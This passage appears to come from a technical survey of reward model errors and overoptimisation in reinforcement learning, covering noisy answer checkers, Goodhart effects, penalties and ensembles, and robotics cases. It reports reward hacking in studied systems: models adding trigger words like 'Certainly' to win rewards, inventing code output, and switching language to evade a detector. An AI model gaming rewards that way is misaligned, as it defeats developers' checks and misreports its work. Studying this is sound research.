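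Shang and colleagues tested whether these distinctions help in choosing a reward model. Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model scores the preferred answer highest. Their variant does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The variant usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to probable answers did not consistently help.

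A second experiment tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the untrained model met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from partial credit, but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the two starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

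In some exceptions, partial credit quickly taught the model both constraints even though it initially met them at different rates, and even when the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward also provides almost nothing to learn from if the model hardly ever meets both constraints. For such cases, Shang and colleagues point to earlier work that started with partial credit and later switched to the stricter reward.

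### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A policy can learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly. Suppose the policy gives two answers with equal probability. The better answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. If the model scores the answers 1 and 0, that rate is 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.50, the rate is 0.0025. Developers could multiply all the scores by 100, but this may not be practical if the model uses the rest of its range for answers the policy almost never gives.

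In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the spread of the scores given to a policy's own answers. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. The limit applies to gains in both true and predicted reward, however accurate the reward model is.

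In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward model, fitted to comparisons of the policy's own answers, had a variance of 0.630 and ranked 66 per cent of such pairs correctly. They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order, which gave a variance of 0.111 and perfect accuracy. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models.

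For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a fitted model worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models and could fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain. These figures come from only a few rewards, including one that the researchers deliberately made accurate but low in variance. The researchers note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

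High variance isn't enough either. In a comparison of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in predicted reward, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the language model, because each language model gives different answers, which changes the variance of the rewards.

A model fitted to a known reward with squared error learns to average the rewards of inputs that look alike, which is one likely cause of low variance.

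### Wrong verdicts from answer checkers

Answer checkers, which are meant to provide the exact reward, also make mistakes. A checker that compares text may reject 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. It also cites false-positive rates of 35 to 66.8 per cent for language-model judges when an answer opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

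The simplest theory treats these mistakes as random. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, its average verdict is

E[verdict] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the average reward is 0.8 for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones. Correct answers still get more reward, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

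Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this gap J and study its effect on GRPO, a common training method for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a simplified model with one good and one bad type of answer, the probability p of a bad answer changes at the rate

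dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise affects only how fast it falls. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. In experiments on Python programming with artificial noise, the policy also switched from improving to getting worse at J = 0. The theory requires the untrained policy to give a correct answer at least occasionally.

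Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for known error rates. The first replaces each verdict with (verdict − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). In the example, an acceptance becomes 1.29 and a rejection −0.14, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The second needs only ρ₁. It weights the policy update by ρ₁ for an accepted answer and by ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then have no effect on average, while wrong ones become less probable. The researchers apply both corrections after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel the first.

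One of their tests casts doubt on the idea that noise only slows learning. The checker accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers, and rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. J was therefore positive for every format. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6 per cent after training without corrections. With the two corrections, it averaged 31.2 and 31.9 per cent.

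Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, look more closely at errors that follow a pattern. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that has an exact checker, and then introduced errors into the checker's verdicts:

| Error in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final performance |
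| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final performance |
| Rejects correct answers in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct one | Performance levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Performance levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Performance collapses to nearly zero |

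False rejections did limited damage because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. False acceptances were more harmful because, once nearly every response received a reward of 1, the reward no longer distinguished right responses from wrong ones. By then, J had fallen to about zero, even if it was high at the start.

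Models trained with the trigger word "Certainly" put it before mostly sound reasoning, while those trained with "python" wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found a similar pattern with three-word trigger phrases. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse, while those that tended to accompany correct answers made performance level off. Rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers usually became rarer and had little effect.

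A checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. When the researchers halved the range of accepted wrong answers, keeping only those above or only those below the correct one, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, especially for one model. Using the exact checker every tenth step largely fixed the cases where performance had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

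Real checkers can have persistent errors without such drastic results. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests always accept some wrong programs. After 400 steps, the model trained with the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new tasks, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.75 points. The differences for two other models of similar size also stayed within the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

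An audit of all 2,821 false acceptances in the first model's training confirmed that about 48 per cent of them had rewarded wrong code. But their share did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. A likely reason these results differ from Egashira's is that "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, while each faulty program passed because of a gap in one task's tests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

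### Good results from meaningless rewards

In a few experiments, policies did well even though the reward was wrong almost everywhere. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied training only on fixed sets of recorded experience. On many standard datasets, the algorithms learned good policies even when the researchers set every reward to zero or reversed its sign.

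The proposed explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that the recordings don't cover, together with the fact that the recordings often contain mainly sensible behaviour. If every corridor recording showed an agent walking straight to the goal, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would copy that route under any reward. If some recordings also showed agents walking into the wall, a wrong reward could lead the algorithm to prefer that. The protection against wrong rewards therefore depends on the data, and an agent that can try new actions doesn't have it.

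Shao and colleagues (2025) reported a similar surprise for language models in *Spurious Rewards*, where Qwen2.5-Math models improved greatly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with random rewards. A random reward has J = 0, and the basic equation of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic change in that case. The equation leaves out clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a probability. Zhang attributes the gains to clipping bias.

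Suppose clipping stops an update from pushing a word's probability further once it has changed by 20 per cent in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 per cent, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never stops an upward push, but it does stop a downward push at 0.72. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so on balance training makes words that were already probable more probable. This can improve accuracy if the model's most common way of solving problems is a good one. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

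Wu and colleagues (2025) later questioned the benchmark too, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems from a partial statement, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Egashira and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and Kang in which randomised answer keys made performance collapse, while wrong answers from another language model reduced the gains from training.

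## What happens when the policy is optimised harder

An answer can have the highest predicted reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Training on predictions favours both kinds of answer equally, so a more thorough search for high predictions also finds larger overestimates.

Suppose a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. All the answers have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The error of the chosen answer is nevertheless positive on average:

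| Number of answers | Expected prediction for the chosen answer | Expected error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

For large n, the expected error is roughly 0.1 × √(2 ln n), which grows without limit but more and more slowly.

The choice does no harm here because all the answers are equally good. If the true rewards vary too, and are also normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that an answer's expected true advantage over the average is a fixed share of its predicted advantage:

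share = Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If both standard deviations are 1, the share is one half. The best of 1,000 answers then has a predicted reward about 4.6 above average and a true reward about 2.3 above average, whereas choosing with a perfect reward model would give an answer 3.2 above average. The errors make the search less effective, but searching through more answers still raises the true reward.

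Independent normal errors therefore can't explain overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. One explanation is that the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length. A policy trained on that model may then write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

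### Experiments with a gold model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using their 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward. They fitted smaller reward models to about 90,000 of its comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each fitted model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

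They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀:

KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives

If every answer the new policy gives is 20 times as probable as before, the KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

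- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the results and did not derive them from a theory. However, they settled on the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then held for up to 60,000.

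The formulas imply that the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, if the formula holds that far. KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain. At equal predicted reward, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

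Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of all sizes, while β fell as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it.

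Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its predicted and gold rewards was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Stronger agents can do worse under rewards with other kinds of mistakes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine faulty rewards in four environments. As the agent's model grew more capable, the true reward dropped in five cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a failure in one of these environments, a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward depends on everyone's travel time, but the faulty reward measures average speed. Optimising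 the faulty reward leads the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. The researchers wrote all nine rewards by hand, so the results don't show how often a fitted model makes such mistakes.

### What later experiments found

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also occurs with direct alignment, where developers train the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment well, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation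 and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best achievable gain. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

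Here K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. In this simplified setting, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M. That answer's expected reward grows as slowly as the expected error in the first table. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

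Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. For the smallest fitted model, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 for ln M, 80.3 for √M and 57.1 for M. The difference between √ln M and ln M is small, but √ln M fitted significantly better for the larger fitted models. The theory implies that developers should let the allowed KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The researchers selected from existing answers and have yet to test the rule by training a policy.

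A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a policy with a higher peak rating. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained on the verdict-only judges reached higher ratings from the gold judge.

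With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had not been fitted to the gold labels. The policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The gold judge is also imperfect. The researchers trained it on Reddit votes to rank human-written stories, and it agreed with only 79 per cent of held-out votes.

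### Why the true return turns down

These experiments show that the true reward often rises and then falls, but the formulas don't explain why. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for every state-action pair, each weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. The possible visit frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return.

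Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions. Their true rewards are 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, but the reward model predicts 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The agent starts by choosing each action equally often:

| Stage of training | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| C reaches zero | 43% | 57% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
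| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At first, both A and B replace the useless action C, so the true reward rises even though B's share grows more than A's. Once C is gone, the predicted reward can rise only if B replaces A, which lowers the true reward although the reward model's errors haven't changed.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grids, trees and random environments, with randomly generated pairs of true and faulty rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

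Their explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. Developers first choose an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and predicted rewards, treated as vectors after removing differences that affect all policies equally. This angle is closely related to the STARC distances. They then stop before the first update for which

(rise in predicted return) / (distance moved by the visitation distribution) < sin θ × (length of the predicted reward vector)

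In the example, the angle is 63 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.52. While C is shrinking, the left-hand side is 0.59, so training continues. When B starts to replace A, the left-hand side drops to 0.14 and the rule stops training at the peak. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was below about 14 degrees would have continued training to the end.

When the limit was correct, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. However, it guards against the worst possible true reward within the angle, so it often stopped training while the true return was still rising. Stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the return, depending on the environment. The rule also requires the visitation distribution, which is hard to estimate in large environments.

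Developers who can compute the true reward at least sometimes have better options. They can estimate the angle directly, or regularly measure the current policy's true return and keep the best version.

### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models commonly subtract a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

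A KL penalty can also fail completely if very large errors are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with their size than any exponential function. Suppose the reward model overestimates the reward of one in a million of the starting policy's answers by at least 1,000, and of one in a trillion by at least a million. If the trained policy gives answers with an error of 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average predicted reward rises by 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.08. Giving answers with an error of a million one time in 100,000 produces the same rise with a KL divergence of 0.00015. In both cases the policy's other answers stay the same, so its true reward barely changes.

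Normally distributed errors don't allow this. If their standard deviation is 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 can raise the average error by at most 0.4. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and true rewards are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

The researchers examined two public reward models to see which case is more realistic, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for word sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, which is a small gain for that much divergence. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

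Even a small change in the choice of actions can add up over a long episode. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose faulty reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the starting policy in its actions, but leads to dangerous glucose levels. They therefore propose a penalty on the change in the visitation distribution, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

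χ² = average of (μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) − 1) over the states and actions the new policy visits

Here μ and μ₀ are the visitation distributions of the new and starting policies. Chi-squared penalises visits to situations that are rare under the starting policy much more strongly than KL does. In the corridor, suppose the starting policy enters cell 2 on 1 per cent of its steps, and count only whether each step enters that cell. The looping policy's KL divergence is then about 12 times that of the direct route, but its chi-squared divergence is about 34 times as large.

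Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true return. If r is the correlation between the true and predicted rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, and each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (predicted gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a predicted gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With χ² = 22, about that of the looping policy, the predicted gain would have to exceed 2.8 to guarantee any improvement. The bound also requires the starting policy to have some chance of visiting everything the new policy visits. The averages in the bound use per-step returns, so longer episodes do not inflate them.

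They tested the penalties in five environments. Four have handwritten faulty rewards, and the fifth uses a small fitted reward model to train a language model, with a larger one as the true reward. These are median true returns from five runs, at the best penalty strength tried:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Insulin control (thousands) | Language model | Watering tomatoes |
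|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the KL penalty on actions gave no real improvement over the starting policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The chi-squared penalty did better in every column, though only slightly for the language model, where a whole answer counts as one action and the two visitation measures are therefore the same. However, the chi-squared penalty requires developers to train an extra network to estimate the divergence, and it keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. In the pandemic task, this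 restriction left the policy far below one trained on the true reward.

### Pessimistic and bounded scores

Developers can also change the predicted reward itself by training several reward models and averaging their predictions. If five models have independent errors of equal size, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √5, and the expected overestimate in best-of-n sampling falls by the same factor. A more pessimistic version uses the lowest prediction, so an answer scores highly only if all the models rate it highly. Neither version helps if all the models make the same mistake, which is likely when they learn from the same incomplete data.

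*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests such groups of models against a gold model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi describe the earlier paper's improvement from simple averaging as limited, but consider groups combined with pessimistic scoring promising. Running several models also takes more computation. WARM needs less because it averages the weights of several networks into a single reward model.

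Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared WARM with methods that limit the reward. Their own method, PAR, subtracts the predicted reward r_ref of a reference answer from that of the policy's answer and applies a sigmoid function:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

The sigmoid gives a reward of 0.5 to an answer that scores the same as the reference, 0.88 to one that scores 2 points higher, and 0.998 to one that scores 6 points higher. Raising the lead from 6 to 10 points adds only 0.002, so the policy gains little from exploiting very high predictions. However, the sigmoid does not change which answer ranks highest, so it can weaken the incentive to exploit an error but not remove it.

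The researchers trained a language model with 2 billion parameters and measured how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred its answers to those of the starting model, with a correction for length. They tested the policy at the end of one pass through the data and also at its best point during training, which they chose on a separate set of prompts:

| Method | Win rate at the end | Win rate at the best point |
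|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping rewards around their running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| WARM, five averaged reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Clipping probably failed because the running average rises with the policy's rewards, and the clipping limits rise with that average. PAR's final score is slightly higher than its best-point score because the best point on one set of prompts may not be the best on another.

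Without any remedy, the policy collapsed by the end of training, but its best version was as good as the best from any other method. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does not improve peak performance. It instead lets developers stop training at almost any time without losing much. When they doubled the training time, performance deteriorated under WARM and rescaling but held up under PAR. They still expect reward hacking to occur eventually under any of these methods. The evidence is also specific to the training algorithm, since they saw no reward hacking with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, even without PAR.

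### Refitting the model to the new policy

None of these remedies corrects the reward model's errors. Developers can correct them by repeatedly labelling the current policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and retraining the policy. This is especially attractive when a program supplies the labels. But if the program needs a simulator's internal state, it can label new behaviour only inside the simulator.

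Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of refitting. If the total distance d is split evenly over k rounds and the coefficients stay the same, refitting adds β × d × ln k to the final gold reward. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. Refitting doesn't recover the loss already included in α, such as the waste from selecting independent errors.

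Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward models became more robust and the gold reward rose, but most methods gained little after the third round. Every method they tried still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

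Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, and fitting takes more computation each round. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was also reliable, though it discards the previous rounds' policy training. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even though the new reward model had been trained on their mistakes.

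## Experiments in games, simulated control and robotics

A game or simulator can compute the true reward exactly, unlike a gold model. The earliest experiments in these settings, from 2020 to 2023, used networks and tasks that are small by current standards, so their results are more useful for explaining how failures happen than for estimating how often they happen today.

### Models that learned a different rule

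Michaud and colleagues used recordings of an expert policy to fit the grid-world model that rewarded the agent whenever no goal was visible. In each episode, a goal square appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the model received images of the grid from before and after each move. The researchers calculated how much the predicted reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Nearly all the pixels that affected the prediction were in the second image. This suggested that the model had not learned the true rule, because applying that rule requires the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent now covers it.

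They guessed the model's rule from this and tested it with counterfactual inputs, which are images that ordinary play would not produce:

| Image after the move | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covers the only goal (ordinary play) | 1 | Close to 1 |
| There is no goal in the grid | 0 | Close to 1 |
| The agent covers one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| The agent covers a goal and many others are visible | 1 | Far below 0 |

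The model predicted the wrong rewards for all three altered images. When the researchers put goals in both corners, it predicted about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for other moves, instead of 1 and 0. Reaching a goal still earned the most, so policies trained on the model had almost the same true return as policies trained on the exact reward. But Michaud and colleagues point out that in a grid with an object that removes the goals, the model would reward an agent for going to that object, although the agent's true return would be 0.

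In the Atari games, the researchers blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The position of the ball mattered most in Breakout, a brick-breaking game, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. The displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward in Seaquest but one step later in Breakout, so only the Seaquest model could predict the reward from a change in the display. When they hid the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became noisy.

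They then trained new policies for 10 million steps on either the exact reward or a fitted model. The display had been visible while the models learned, but was hidden from some of the policies:

| Game | Return, exact reward | Return, fitted reward | Fitted as a share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
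| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The score display doesn't explain most of this loss. The Breakout model did not depend on the display, but its policies lost just as much, and the Seaquest policy kept a larger share of the return when the display was hidden. Each setting has only one figure, though, and policies trained on the exact reward also did worse without the display, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Another possible cause is that the models learned from an expert's games, while a new policy starts by playing badly.

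Predictions can also look wrong when they differ from the true reward only by harmless shaping. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) tried to remove the shaping before inspecting a model. They trained a second network to assign a potential to each state, added the corresponding shaping reward to the model's output, and adjusted the potentials to make the result as sparse or as smooth as possible. When they disguised a simple grid-world reward with random shaping, this method recovered a reward close to the original.

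Reward models fitted to comparisons from the true reward remained noisy after the same treatment. In mountain car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the method did produce clean rewards from shaped versions of the exact reward, so the noise left in the fitted models was probably real error. Such errors would not necessarily mislead a policy. The grid-world model of Michaud and colleagues had large errors, yet policies trained on it still performed well.

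### High test accuracy and useless policies

In other experiments, a reward model that learned the wrong rule ruined the policy trained on it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used known rewards to compare recordings of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons per task, though only 324 recordings are needed to form that many pairs.

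The models ranked held-out recordings well, but most of the policies trained on them failed:

| Task | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | True return, exact reward | True return, fitted reward | Success, exact reward | Success, fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −5.6 | −42.7 | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 128.9 | −27.4 | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 248.4 | −47.2 | 97.0% | 1.3% |

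In the reaching task, the fitted model gave a total reward of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and only 3.4 to the policy trained on the exact reward. Reinforcement learning was therefore not at fault for the bad behaviour, since it had found a policy that the model scored very highly.

In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly all the recordings. Suppose the spoon's position is +10 when it is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind it. In the recordings, a lower number usually meant a better result, so the model learned to reward low numbers instead of numbers close to 0. The policy then moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

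In the reaching task, the policy folded the robot's arm and spun it very fast. High speeds were weakly correlated with high rewards in the recordings, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed. This bonus matters little at ordinary speeds, but it can outweigh everything else when the arm spins much faster than in any recording. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the model's inputs greatly improved the policy, because the true reward doesn't depend on them. Removing irrelevant inputs could not fix the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on.

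A reward model may also need information that the policy can do without. In another version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but 4.0 per cent when it could not. In the latter case, the policies moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the exact reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without observing the food, because the reward reflected whether its movements had caused a spill.

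The scratching task was difficult even when the inputs included all the relevant information. A scratch counts only if the robot touches a new point near the itch without pressing too hard. More data, a larger network and error-free comparisons did not produce a successful policy, but performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened. Adding such an input is easy when the true reward is known, but it gives the reward model much of what it was supposed to learn.

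Errors in the comparisons made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy trained on fewer comparisons. EPIC, the distance that ignores scale and shaping, was also misleading when Tien and colleagues calculated it on the training recordings, because the models fitted to faulty comparisons appeared closer to the true reward than those fitted to correct ones. The order was reversed when EPIC was calculated on the behaviour of the trained policies.

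Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the reward model's training data. Performance got even worse, because the penalty relied on another trained network and the policy learned to exploit that network too. This was a preliminary test of one kind of penalty, so it doesn't contradict the better results with penalties for moving away from a competent starting policy.

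### Training a new policy on a frozen model

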